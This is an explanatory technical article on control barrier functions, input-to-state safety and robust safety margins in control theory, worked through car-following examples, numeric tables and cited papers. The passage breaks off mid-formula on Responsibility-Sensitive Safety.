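# Input-to-state safety and safety margins when disturbances come from people, markets and software

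## Safe sets, barrier functions and disturbances

Input-to-state safety is a concept from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with controlling machines and processes automatically. A system has this property if it stays within a permitted set of states when undisturbed and, when disturbed, strays outside that set only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. A safety margin is an older and looser idea. It is the distance, money or capacity that someone holds in reserve between normal operation and a forbidden boundary. To choose a margin, or to know how far a system might stray, a designer needs an upper limit on the size of the disturbance. Control engineers mostly had sensor errors, wind and imperfect motors in mind, and they can often find the limit for those by measurement. It is much less clear how to find it when the disturbance is a driver's decision,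 a fall in a share price or the behaviour of another computer program.

### A car behind another car

Take a car with automatic cruise control that follows a car with a human driver, who may brake at any moment. Three quantities describe the situation well enough for a first analysis: the gap D between the bumpers, the speed v of the following car and the speed v_L of the leader. Together they form the state, written x. The control, written u, is whatever the controller can set directly, which here is the following car's own acceleration (negative when it brakes). Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, use these equations of motion for an automated truck:

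D' = v_L − v,  v' = u,  v_L' = a_L

The prime means "rate of change", and a_L is the leader's acceleration. Control theorists write systems like this one in the general form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, called control-affine. The term f(x), the drift, is how the state changes when the controller does nothing, and g(x) specifies which parts of the state the control changes and how strongly. In the example, f = (v_L − v, 0, a_L) and g = (0, 1, 0), because the controller acts only on its own car's speed. The control appears only multiplied by g(x), never squared or inside another function, which reduces the computation needed later.

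The safe set is the set of states x that the designer permits. A single function h defines it as all x with h(x) ≥ 0, where h is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) requires a gap of at least 1.8 seconds of travel, so h(x) = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap and v is the speed. The figure comes from "half the speedometer", a rule of thumb for drivers that gives a gap of 36 metres at 72 km/h (20 metres per second).

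Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that some states satisfy every constraint but still lead unavoidably to a violation. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h two metres behind a stationary lorry has not yet hit it, but can no longer avoid doing so. Designers therefore want the safe set to be forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it for all later time.

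### The barrier condition

In the 1940s Nagumo found the exact test for forward invariance in a system without a controller. When h is smooth and its slope does not vanish on the boundary, the set is forward invariant if and only if h never decreases at boundary points. But a controller that applies this rule only at the boundary switches abruptly there. Some later work required that h never decrease anywhere, which is far too strict, because a car that starts 200 metres behind its leader could then never use any of its surplus headway.

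The modern condition, whose history Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace, lies between those two. A function h is a control barrier function if at every relevant state some available control u satisfies

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate of change of h, split in two. L_f h is the part due to the drift, and it equals the gradient of h times f. L_g h is the effect of one unit of control on that rate. On the right side, the designer picks the function α, which must be zero at zero and always increase. It sets how fast h may fall at a given distance from the boundary.

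For the two cars L_f h is v_L − v and L_g h is −1.8. Alan and colleagues use α(h) = 0.1h, with time in seconds, for their truck. With the same choice here the condition becomes an upper limit on acceleration, u ≤ (v_L − v + 0.1h)/1.8. Some values for a following car that travels at 20 m/s:

| Gap | Leader's speed | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 m | 20 m/s | 18 m | 1.0 m/s² |
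| 36 m | 20 m/s | 0 m | 0 m/s² |
| 36 m | 15 m/s | 0 m | −2.8 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | −6 m | −0.3 m/s² |

When h is large, the car may move closer. The permitted rate of decline shrinks with h, and at h = 0 the right side of the condition is zero, so h may not fall at all. With this α, h can lose at most a tenth of its current value per second, so it can approach zero but never cross it. If h starts at 18 metres, it is still at least 6.6 metres after ten seconds and at least 2.4 metres after twenty.

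The last row of the table shows that the condition also helps outside the safe set. There, h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so the condition forces h to rise, and a car that is too close must drop back. Ames and colleagues stress this in their 2019 survey because noise and modelling errors push real systems over the boundary. They also report a converse, that h passes the barrier test if the safe set is closed and bounded, some controller can keep the system inside it, and the slope of h meets the same condition as before. Under these conditions, the test does not reject any set that a controller could protect.

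Finding a suitable h can still be hard. Alan and colleagues give the example of an inverted pendulum that a motor balances from below. An ellipse in angle and angular speed can serve as the safe set, but the simplest such ellipse fails. When the pendulum is momentarily still at the edge of the ellipse, the motor's torque has no immediate effect on h, and nothing else makes the condition hold with a margin. Adding a term that mixes angle and speed tilts the ellipse and fixes the problem.

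### The safety filter

Most designers already have a controller that works well in ordinary conditions, such as one that holds the desired speed and saves fuel. A safety filter keeps that controller and checks each action it proposes. If k(x) is the proposed action, the filter finds the u that minimises ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to the barrier condition. Because the system is control-affine, the condition is linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough to repeat continually while driving.

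With only one control, the filter needs no solver. For the following car, it takes the smaller of the proposed acceleration and the highest permitted one. If the cruise control's proposed acceleration is 0.5 m/s² and the limit is 1.0 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If the leader then slows to 15 m/s with the gap at 36 metres, the filter replaces the 0.5 m/s² with −2.8 m/s². Schoellig and colleagues describe other kinds of filter, including some that compute the largest possible safe set in advance and others that check before each action whether an escape route remains. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the idea beyond vehicles with a hypothetical filter for a chatbot that is helping a child prepare food. The filter changes the chatbot's reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

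The permitted acceleration in the table is calculated without any limit on braking. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with 36 metres between them, and the leader brakes to a stop at 10 m/s². A follower that obeys the barrier condition has to brake harder and harder, reaching about 6.7 m/s² at the moment the leader stops. That is possible on dry tarmac but not on ice, where the filter's problem then has no solution. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues replace h with a stricter function, whose safe set contains only states from which the car can keep its headway without exceeding a fixed deceleration. How strict that function must be depends on how hard the leader can brake.

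### Disturbances that the controller can cancel, and others

A disturbance is any influence on the system that the controller neither chooses nor predicts exactly. It appears as the term w(x)d in the equation x' = f(x) + g(x)u + w(x)d, where d is the disturbance and w(x) describes the part of the system it acts on.

A disturbance is matched if it enters through the same channel as the control, so the controller could cancel it if its value were known. In Alan and colleagues' truck example, the controller commands an acceleration u, but the engine and brakes deliver a different one, so the real equation is v' = u + d. If d were known to be 1 m/s², the controller could command 1 m/s² less. The leader's braking is an unmatched disturbance because it changes v_L, which the follower's pedals can't affect. The follower can only respond by changing its own speed. Other people's choices are usually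 unmatched too. For example, a bank can sell its shares when the price falls, but it can't cancel the fall.

Cohen, Ong and Ames (2026), in *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping*, explain why the distinction between matched and unmatched disturbances matters for proofs. The difficult states are those where the control has no immediate effect on h, so that L_g h = 0. A matched disturbance acts through the same channel as the control, so it has no immediate effect on h in those states either. A barrier function designed without disturbances in mind will therefore generally still work after a standard strengthening of the condition. An unmatched disturbance can push h down in those states, where the control cannot immediately counteract it.

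How hard a disturbance is to handle depends partly on how safety is defined. Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions*, also study cruise control, but they require only a fixed minimum distance, h = D − D_min. The follower's acceleration doesn't appear until the second derivative of this h. An unmatched disturbance to the closing speed appears in the first derivative, so the second derivative contains the disturbance's own rate of change. The usual method therefore needs a limit on the disturbance and another on how fast it can vary. Some disturbances, such as gusts of wind, vary too abruptly for the second limit to exist. The headway rule h = D − 1.8v avoids part of this problem because it includes the follower's speed, so the control always affects the first derivative of h. The brakes may still not be strong enough to keep the car safe.

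### What a designer can promise

Once disturbances are in the model, "the system stays in the safe set" splits into three different promises.

The strictest guarantee is that the system stays in the original safe set for every disturbance up to a stated size δ, the disturbance bound. To provide it, a designer plans for the worst case. If the following car's actuators may be off by as much as δ, the filter lowers the highest permitted acceleration by δ. A designer can also treat other decision-makers as the disturbance. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) has each agent assume that the others will take whichever action is worst for the shared safety condition. If every agent finds an acceptable action on that assumption, the group is safe whatever the others choose. But an agent may find none, even when a central planner who knew everyone's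 actions would have found a solution.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) formulates a weaker guarantee, input-to-state safety, for safe sets of this kind. The system may leave the safe set, but only by a limited amount that grows with the disturbance. A following car might drop somewhat below its 1.8-second gap without hitting the leader. Whether that is acceptable depends on what lies just outside the safe set.

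A designer can also promise that the system will stay in the safe set with a stated probability over a stated number of time steps. The promise needs a time limit because a random disturbance of unlimited size will eventually push the system out, as Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*. In the simulations in *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024), probability estimates for leaving a slightly enlarged safe set were much less conservative than the worst-case limit from input-to-state safety.

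Checking the worst-case guarantee requires a value for δ, and so does stating in metres how far an input-to-state-safe system may stray. Wang and colleagues write that almost all existing robust designs require a known bound on the disturbance, while Mestres and colleagues say such bounds are uncommon in practice. Wang and colleagues offer a design that needs no known bound, because it adds a correction that grows towards infinity as the system nears the boundary and so outweighs any finite disturbance. However, their guarantee places no limit on the control, and a car's brakes can only apply so much force, so the maximum size of the disturbance still seems to matter for real equipment.

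### Where a bound can come from

Physics sometimes provides the bound. Tyre grip limits how hard the leader can brake. Alan and colleagues allow for 10 m/s², which is slightly more than the acceleration of gravity and about the limit for ordinary road tyres. Even this bound covers only braking, since a leader that hits a wall stops faster.

A bound on a disturbance can also rest on a rule that people usually obey. An automated car planning an emergency stop might assume that the driver behind has left a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, which is 36 metres at 72 km/h, but that driver is physically able to follow at ten metres.

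Sometimes a mechanism enforces the limit on a disturbance. Ames and colleagues' cruise-control design caps the wheel force in software to keep the people inside comfortable, typically well below what the car could produce. For the driver behind, that cap limits how hard the car will brake under cruise control, as long as the software works and nobody overrides it with the pedal.

Engineers can estimate the size of a disturbance from recorded data. Alan and colleagues found that their truck's actual acceleration differed from the commanded acceleration by at most about 4 m/s², and they set the bound δ at 4.5. For moving agents, *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (2023) uses recorded trajectories to estimate how wrong its predictions of their movements tend to be. The method needs the recorded behaviour to resemble the behaviour the robot will meet,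 and the paper argues that its robot is unlikely to change what the others do very much. But people, unlike a truck's drivetrain, may change their behaviour in response to being predicted, which would make the records out of date.

The remaining source is assumption. In *Safe Control Synthesis Using Environmentally Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Hamdipoor, Meskin and Cassandras (2023) treat the lead vehicle as an uncertain environment and assume fixed limits on the error in its measured state and on how fast that error changes. Engineers can formally record such assumptions in the operational design domain, which *Human-AI Safety* describes as the conditions and behavioural assumptions under which a system can be expected to operate safely. The truck's controller, for example, is designed for city driving, on the assumption that the leader never exceeds 20 m/s, which becomes false within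 seconds on a motorway.

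## Theorems for disturbances of known size

Input-to-state safety is modeled on an older property, input-to-state stability. A system is input-to-state stable if a disturbance of limited size can only hold it a limited distance from its resting point. Stability doesn't show how close the system comes to an unsafe state, so Romdlony and Jayawardhana (2017), in *Robustness Analysis of Systems’ Safety through a New Notion of Input-to-State Safety*, defined a similar property for safety. It requires the distance between the state and a set of unsafe states to stay above a lower bound. This bound is a quantity that grows with the starting distance and with time, minus an amount that grows with the disturbance. If the bound is negative, the system may reach the unsafe set. An engineer can use the inequality to find how large a disturbance the system can take from a given starting point, or how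 far from the unsafe set it has to start if the size of the disturbance is known.

Earlier tests required the safety condition to hold for every possible disturbance at every state, even right next to the unsafe set. Romdlony and Jayawardhana considered this too restrictive, because a small disturbance can push a real system into the unsafe set when it is already that close. The idea behind input-to-state safety may be older than the name. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, trace it to 2006 work on nonovershooting control, which requires a system to reach a target without passing it.

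Kolathaya and Ames adapted the definition to safe sets of the form h(x) ≥ 0. They had a practical reason. In earlier experiments with barrier functions, small sensing errors had taken vehicles over the edges of narrow lanes, and delays had caused collisions between robots. The usual remedy was a buffer, but there was no theory of how large it should be. Their definition uses an enlarged set, which contains all x with

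h(x) + γ(‖d‖) ≥ 0.

Here ‖d‖ is the largest size the disturbance reaches, and γ is a function that is zero at zero and always increases. The safe set is input-to-state safe (ISSf) if the enlarged set is forward invariant for every disturbance up to some size. With no disturbance, the two sets are the same.

### Why the enlarged set is invariant

The proof begins with an inequality that the controller has to secure. Whenever the disturbance is no larger than δ,

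h' ≥ −α(h) − ι(δ),

where h' is the rate of change of h, α is the function from the barrier condition, and ι is another function that is zero at zero and always increases. Without the last term this would be the ordinary barrier condition. The last term lets the disturbance push h down faster than the ordinary condition permits, by at most ι(δ).

Now choose γ(δ) so that α(−γ(δ)) = −ι(δ), and take any state on the boundary of the enlarged set. At that state h = −γ(δ), so −α(h) = ι(δ), and the inequality becomes

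h' ≥ ι(δ) − ι(δ) = 0.

So h is not decreasing anywhere on the boundary of the enlarged set. If the gradient of h is also nonzero everywhere on that boundary, Nagumo's theorem implies that the enlarged set is forward invariant.

Outside the safe set, the barrier condition pushes the system back, harder the further out it is. At depth γ(δ), this push equals the disturbance's largest possible effect. For some choices of h and α, the push has a maximum that a large enough disturbance can exceed, so Kolathaya and Ames state their theorem for disturbances up to a limit.

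If α(h) = α_c h, with α_c a positive constant, the depth is ι(δ)/α_c. The system takes time to approach this depth. If it starts at h = 0, the inequality implies that after t seconds h is at least −(ι(δ)/α_c)(1 − e^(−α_c t)). With α_c = 0.1 per second, a disturbance that lasts two seconds can push the system to at most 18% of the full depth, and one that lasts ten seconds to at most 63%.

Lyu and colleagues prove a converse. If the safe set is closed and bounded, and the system is ISSf and returns towards the set after a disturbance, then some function h satisfies an inequality of this kind. A designer who looks for such a function therefore doesn't rule out any system with these properties.

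### How the controller secures the inequality

Kolathaya and Ames add a term to the barrier condition, and Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, divide that term by a positive number ε that the designer chooses. The safety filter then has to find a control u with

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_g h‖²/ε.

Suppose the disturbance is matched, so that the system receives u + d instead of u. The disturbance changes h' by L_g h d, which is at worst −‖L_g h‖δ. Hence

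h' ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_g h‖²/ε − ‖L_g h‖δ.

The last two terms are a quadratic in ‖L_g h‖, and completing the square gives

‖L_g h‖²/ε − ‖L_g h‖δ = (‖L_g h‖/√ε − √ε δ/2)² − εδ²/4.

A square is never negative, so the right side is at least −εδ²/4. This is the inequality that the proof needs, with ι(δ) = εδ²/4. For α(h) = α_c h, a system that starts in the safe set therefore always satisfies

h ≥ −εδ²/(4α_c).

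Halving ε halves the guaranteed depth, while doubling the disturbance bound quadruples it.

For the car with the 1.8-second headway rule, L_g h = −1.8, so the added term lowers the highest permitted acceleration by 1.8/ε, or 0.5 m/s² when ε = 3.6. If the engine and brakes can be off by 1 m/s² and α_c is 0.1, the theorem guarantees h ≥ −9 metres. At 20 m/s the gap may therefore shrink from 36 metres to 27. The car can get that close if the cruise control keeps commanding the highest permitted acceleration and the actuators keep adding 1 m/s² to every command. The theorem's limit is exact here because ‖L_g h‖ equals εδ/2, which makes the completed square in the proof zero.

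### An example where the limit is loose

Kolathaya and Ames use the one-state system x' = −x + x²u and the safe set x ≤ 2, so h = 2 − x. Without control or disturbance, x shrinks towards zero and the safe set is invariant.

With the control still at u = 0 and a constant disturbance of 1, the equation becomes x' = −x + x². At x = 2 the right side is 2, so x rises, and the disturbance's effect grows as x². From there, x becomes infinite after 0.69 units of time. Starting at x = 1.5, well inside the safe set, only delays this to 1.1 units.

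Their remedy is the control u = L_g h = −x², which corresponds to ε = 1 and gives h' = x + x⁴ − x²d. Completing the square gives h' ≥ x − d²/4. Since x > x − 2 = −h, the theorem applies with α(h) = h and guarantees x ≤ 2 + d²/4.

With one state, this is easy to compare with the system's actual behavior. At x = 2 the controlled system has x' = 4d − 18, which is not positive when d ≤ 4.5, so the original safe set stays invariant for those disturbances. For larger constant disturbances, x comes to rest where x³ − dx + 1 = 0.

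| Constant disturbance d | Highest x reached from x = 2 | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 7.06 |
| 5 | 2.13 | 8.25 |
| 6 | 2.36 | 11 |
| 10 | 3.11 | 27 |

A disturbance that varies but never exceeds d can't push x above the value in the middle column. At d = 5, the theorem's limit on the excursion is 6.25, while the real excursion is 0.13. The gap widens as d increases, because the real resting point grows roughly as the square root of d and the theorem's limit grows as the square of d.

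Most of the looseness comes from dropping the square. For d = 5, the square is zero only where ‖L_g h‖ = 2.5, at x ≈ 1.58, which is inside the safe set. The theorem treats every other state as if it were equally unfavourable. At x = 8.25, the edge of the guaranteed region, the control pushes h up at a rate of about 4,600 and the disturbance pushes it down at about 340, so the system could never stay there. The theorem's limit is therefore valid but can be a very poor forecast, and a designer who sets aside a margin of that size may give up far more room than the system needs. In systems with many state variables, the exact calculation is often infeasible, and the limit may be all the designer has.

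The guarantee also covers only x ≤ 2. If x starts below −1 and there is no disturbance, the control u = −x² drives it towards minus infinity, which counts as safe here. For systems that must also settle at a target, Kolathaya and Ames add a stability condition to the same quadratic program, which can be relaxed when it conflicts with safety.

### Keeping the original safe set

Some boundaries leave no room for even a small violation. Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, describe ISSf as generally less conservative than planning for the worst case, but warn that its small violations may be unacceptable in safety-critical uses. The stricter alternative is the robust barrier condition, which for a matched disturbance is

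L_f h + L_g h u − ‖L_g h‖δ ≥ −α(h).

The third term is the most that a disturbance of size δ can subtract from h'. If the condition holds with that amount subtracted, the ordinary barrier condition holds for every disturbance up to δ, and the system stays in the original safe set.

For an unmatched disturbance, which enters through its own channel w(x), the subtracted term is ‖L_w h‖δ. Freire and colleagues allow more general sets of disturbances, since disturbances are often lopsided. A car, for example, can brake harder than it can accelerate. The filter has to satisfy the condition only for the worst disturbance, which avoids imposing infinitely many constraints, one for each possible disturbance. If the possible disturbances form a closed, bounded and convex set, the worst one is easy to compute.

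Suppose the gap to the leader can close as much as 0.9 m/s faster than the model predicts. This disturbance acts on D, so L_w h = 1, and the filter has to lower the permitted acceleration by 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 m/s². The leader's braking acts instead on v_L, which does not appear in h = D − 1.8v, so L_w h is zero and the robust condition subtracts nothing. The braking affects h only later, through the leader's falling speed, and the guarantee holds only while the follower can brake hard enough.

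The robust condition and the ISSf condition differ only in the added term. Wherever ‖L_g h‖ is at least εδ, the ISSf term ‖L_g h‖²/ε is at least as large as the robust term ‖L_g h‖δ. In the example with x' = −x + x²u, ‖L_g h‖ is 4 at x = 2, so the ISSf control can resist disturbances up to 4 there. The drift, which pulls x back towards zero, offsets another 0.5, so the system first leaves its safe set when the disturbance reaches 4.5.

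A robust filter for the same system with δ = 5 requires u ≤ 2/x² − 5. At x = 2 it applies −4.5, only slightly stronger than the ISSf control's −4, and x never passes 2 for any disturbance up to 5. But the filter also has to act earlier, applying −3 at x = 1, where the ISSf control applies −1.

The two controls also behave very differently when the disturbance exceeds its assumed bound. With the robust filter and a disturbance above 5, the system follows x' = −x + 2 + (d − 5)x² from x = 2. At d = 5.1 it comes to rest near 2.76. Above d = 5.125 there is no resting point and x grows without limit, while the ISSf control still keeps x to 2.36 at d = 6. Underestimating the disturbance bound by less than 3% is therefore enough to turn guaranteed safety into unbounded growth. This system is an extreme case because x² multiplies the disturbance. In the car example ‖L_g h‖ is constant, and if the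 brakes can respond, exceeding the bound by 0.1 m/s² can lower h by at most 1.8 metres.

Alan and colleagues mention that a designer can also protect the original set by choosing a smaller safe set whose enlarged version still fits inside the original. For example, to guarantee x ≤ 2 against disturbances up to 1, the controller can treat x ≤ 1.75 as its safe set, because the theorem limits the excursion to 0.25. When the theorem's limit is loose, this method excludes many states unnecessarily. For disturbances up to 5, it gives x ≤ −4.25, which excludes x = 0, where the undisturbed system comes to rest.

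### Tunable input-to-state safety

With a constant ε, the added term acts everywhere, including far from the boundary. Alan and colleagues use the two-state system x₁' = −x₂, x₂' = u + d, with the safe set x₁ ≥ x₂, to show why this is a problem. An ordinary controller, u = x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, brings the undisturbed system to rest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. In their simulation, a disturbance that swings between −3 and 3 periodically drives the system out of the safe set.

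Since L_g h = −1 here, the ISSf correction always subtracts 1/ε from the control, which moves the resting point to x₁ = 1 + 1/ε. A small ε gives a tight guarantee but puts the resting point far from where the designer wanted it.

Their solution, tunable ISSf, replaces the constant with a function ε(h) that is small near the boundary and large deep inside the safe set, so the correction is strong near the boundary and fades deeper inside. The table compares one of their choices, ε(h) = e^(2h − 2), with constant values of ε, using α(h) = h and disturbances up to 3. The example's equations give the resting points and the true worst cases.

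| Controller | Guaranteed by the theorem | True worst case | Undisturbed resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | nothing | h = −2 | x₁ = 1 |
| ε = 1 | h ≥ −2.25 | h = −1 | x₁ = 2 |
| ε = 0.1 | h ≥ −0.23 | stays in safe set | x₁ = 11 |
| ε = e^(2h − 2) | h ≥ −0.20 | stays in safe set | x₁ = 1.43 |

The tunable version has the tightest guarantee of the four and moves the resting point by only 0.43, compared with 10 for the constant ε of 0.1. The table also shows that a constant ε of 0.5 would keep this system in its original safe set, with a resting point at x₁ = 3. But the theorem is loose and guarantees only h ≥ −1.13 for that value, so a designer who relied on it would probably choose a smaller ε and accept a worse resting point.

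The proof hardly changes. Completing the square gives h' ≥ −α(h) − ε(h)δ²/4, and the boundary of the enlarged set lies where the two terms on the right cancel. Alan and colleagues require that ε(h) never decrease as h increases, which ensures that the enlarged set ends at a single value of h and doesn't break into pieces.

Concentrating robustness near the boundary makes sense because invariance depends only on what happens there. Deep inside the safe set, a disturbance can lower h without harm. If the disturbance persists, h falls, ε(h) shrinks, and the correction grows. This works only if the control can still increase near the boundary. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) extends the method to controls of limited strength.

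### Errors that grow with the command

The theorems so far cover disturbances that are added to the command. Worn brakes that deliver 90% of what the controller commands instead cause an error that grows with the command. Lyu and colleagues study this kind of error through the gain margin, the range of factors σ by which the actuators may multiply the command without making the system unsafe. In stability theory, a well-known class of optimal controllers has a gain margin from ½ to infinity, and Lyu and colleagues ask whether safety filters have it too.

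The standard filter often leaves no margin, because it makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 36 metres behind a car that has slowed to 15 m/s, which puts it exactly on the boundary of its safe set. The filter commands braking of 2.8 m/s². If the brakes deliver only 90% of that, h falls by half a metre per second and the car leaves the safe set at once.

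Lyu and colleagues analyse a filter that makes twice the minimum correction. If the cruise control had proposed accelerating at 0.5 m/s² when the car needed to brake at 2.8 m/s², the minimum correction would be 3.3 m/s². Doubling that correction would make the car brake at 6.1 m/s², and half of that braking would still be more than the car needs.

However, doubling the minimum correction does nothing if that correction is zero. They give the example x' = −11.1x − 1 + u with the safe set x ≥ 0. The ordinary controller u = 10.1x + 1 already satisfies the barrier condition, so the filter adds nothing. But at x = 0 this controller only just cancels the drift, so x becomes negative for any σ below 1. In a second example, the drift pushes the system inwards and the ordinary controller pushes it outwards, so extra strength makes the system unsafe at any σ above 1.

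Large disturbances can also cause a kind of runaway that ISSf is supposed to rule out. In the first example with σ = 2, the safe set attracts the system only from x above about −0.11. A disturbance that pushes x any lower sends the system away from the safe set permanently, even if the disturbance then stops.

Their improved controller adds a correction whose effect on h is twice any help the drift and the ordinary controller give, so it no longer depends on that help. The gain margin is then ½ to infinity in every case, and the designer doesn't need to know in advance which way the drift or the ordinary controller pushes. The same margin holds under disturbances, so the system remains ISSf for every σ in the range. However, the improved controller uses more control effort, even when the actuators work perfectly.

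### Disturbances that the control reaches only indirectly

For unmatched disturbances, Cohen and colleagues replace the added term ‖L_g h‖²/ε with ‖L_w h‖²/ε. A designer who does not know the disturbance channel has to use the whole gradient of h, which protects against disturbances in every direction but makes the condition stricter.

At the difficult states, where L_g h = 0, the drift alone has to satisfy

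L_f h > −α(h) + ‖L_w h‖²/ε.

An unmatched disturbance can keep the added term above zero there, so a function h that works without disturbances may fail this test.

Cohen and colleagues make the test easier by letting the filter adjust a factor that multiplies α(h), with a penalty for deviating from a preset value. Because α(h) is positive inside the safe set, a large enough factor always satisfies the condition there. The designer then has to check only the difficult states on the boundary of the set or outside the set.

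If the test still fails, they construct a new h by backstepping, a method for systems in which the control acts through a chain of intermediate states. The designer first treats the intermediate state as the control and works out what value would keep the system safe. The new h then includes a penalty for the difference between the state's actual value and this safe value.

Cruise control with a fixed minimum distance is a simple case. The pedals change the speed, and only the speed changes the gap. If the speed were the control, a safe choice would be

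v_safe = v_L + α_c(D − D_min) − 1/ε,

where the last term allows for a disturbance to the closing speed. The barrier function becomes h = D − D_min − (v − v_safe)²/(2μ), with μ a positive constant. When v differs from v_safe, the pedals affect h immediately. When the two are equal, the pedals have no immediate effect, but the speed is then already the safe one, with the allowance for the disturbance built in.

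Cohen and colleagues work out the construction for two classes of system and illustrate it in simulations of an inverted pendulum and a drone moving in a vertical plane. The drone has to tilt before it can move sideways, so its rotors cannot immediately cancel a sideways gust.

### Robust dynamic safety margins

Backstepping needs a system with a suitable chain of states. Freire and colleagues start instead from a controller that can bring the system to rest at any chosen target, or reference, and keep it near there despite disturbances. Most engineers can design such a controller, though it may not enforce the safety limits. A robust dynamic safety margin is a function of the current state and the reference. It measures how far the system would stay from violating a constraint if this controller took over now and the reference stayed fixed, under the worst-case disturbance.

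The margin can be calculated in two ways. One uses an energy-like function that the controller reduces whenever it is large compared with the disturbance. The margin is then the lowest energy at which the system could reach a constraint, minus its current energy. The reference must also be far enough from the constraints that the disturbance cannot add enough energy for the system to reach them.

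The other way to compute the margin is to predict the undisturbed path to the reference and surround it with a tube that contains every disturbed path. The tube's radius grows from zero towards a maximum proportional to the disturbance bound. The margin is the smallest clearance between the tube and any constraint.

Their main theorem is that any such margin is a robust control barrier function for an enlarged system, in which the filter sets both the control and how the reference moves. The filter's problem always has a solution, because the filter can hold the reference still and switch to the stabilising controller. The construction accounts for control limits, so this fallback never needs more force than the actuators can supply.

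They tested the idea on a simulated object that moves along a line, with x'' = u + d. It had to stay within 0.8 metres of its starting point and below 1.5 m/s, with disturbances of up to 2 m/s² and a control of up to 20 m/s². The ordinary controller steered towards a point 1 metre away, outside the limit. A filter that ignored disturbances was the fastest, but it slightly violated the constraints, and its optimisation problem would sometimes have had no solution if they had not let it relax them. Both robust versions kept every constraint. The tube version approached the limit faster than the energy version but came to rest further away from it, because the tube's shape fitted the constraint poorly. As in the example with x ≤ 2, part of the lost room came from the method of calculation and not from the disturbance itself.

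### What the theorems take as given

All of these results require the designer to know f and g in the model, or to be able to treat the errors in them as part of the disturbance. Alan and colleagues treat them this way in their truck example, where d stands for air drag, rolling resistance, delays and everything else that the simple model leaves out. This works only if the errors stay within a limit as the controller acts. An error that grows with the command may not stay within one, so Lyu and colleagues treat it separately.

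The designer also has to know how the disturbance enters the system. If the model puts it in the wrong channel, the filter corrects for the wrong effect on h. Using the whole gradient of h avoids that mistake, but it still assumes that the disturbance changes only the states in the model. If a following car's model contains just one leader, it has no state for a driver who cuts in from the next lane. When that happens, the gap D can drop instantly from 36 metres to 15. None of the conditions above covers such a jump, because they all limit the rate at which h changes.

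The last requirement is a finite δ. The robust condition contains it, and robust dynamic safety margins need it to set the energy allowance or the width of the tube. ISSf is more flexible because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, it doesn't require the disturbance to lie in a known bounded set. A designer can choose ε, build the filter and prove the theorem without choosing δ. The result is a formula relating the size of the disturbance to the depth of the excursion, so calculating that depth still requires a value for δ. Choosing ε to keep h from falling more than m below zero also requires δ, because ε can be at most 4α_c m/δ². If δ is estimated at half its true value, the largest ε allowed will be four times too large.

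## Calculating what a margin costs

Because underestimating δ is so dangerous, a designer may want to choose a value that nobody could exceed. This is possible for a car following another, since the worst the leading car can do, if it never reverses, is stop instantly. Designing for that case requires more road space between the cars, and a short calculation shows how much.

### Stopping distances

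Suppose the leader brakes with deceleration a_L until it stops. From speed v_L it covers v_L²/(2a_L) metres. The follower, travelling at v, covers vτ metres during its reaction time τ and another v²/(2b) metres while braking with deceleration b. To avoid a collision it needs at least

gap = vτ + v²/(2b) − v_L²/(2a_L).

The disturbance bound is a_L, the hardest braking the designer allows for. If every car in a lane keeps this gap, the lane carries 3,600v/(gap + car length) cars an hour. In the table, both cars are 5 metres long and travel at 20 m/s, with τ = 0.5 seconds and b = 6 m/s².

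| Hardest braking by the leader | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 10 m | 4,800 |
| 8 m/s² | 18.3 m | 3,090 |
| 10 m/s² | 23.3 m | 2,540 |
| 15 m/s² | 30 m | 2,060 |
| Instant stop | 43.3 m | 1,490 |

The gap is finite even in the worst case, but the lane then carries less than a third of the traffic in the first row. The first increases in the bound widen the gap the most. Going from 6 to 7 m/s² adds 4.8 metres, while going from 10 to 11 adds only 1.8.

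Allowing for an instant stop by the car ahead reduces the lane's capacity more at higher speeds, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If every car allows only for braking of up to 6 m/s² by the car ahead, the lane always carries more cars per hour as traffic speeds up. If every car allows for an instant stop, the lane carries at most about 2,010 cars an hour, at about 28 km/h.

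Setting the bound on the leader's braking too low risks a collision. If the follower keeps the 10-metre gap and the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 6, the follower hits it 1.7 seconds later, at a relative speed of about 35 km/h. Even braking at 7 m/s² causes a collision at 20 km/h.

The formula holds only if the follower brakes no harder than the leader. With b = 10 and a_L = 6, the follower needs a gap of 1.9 metres, because the cars come closest while both are still moving. The formula gives a negative gap, which would mean that no gap is needed.

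### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A fuller version of the rule is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed for automated vehicles. They allow for a follower that is still speeding up when the leader brakes. If it can accelerate at up to a_F during the reaction time, the required gap is

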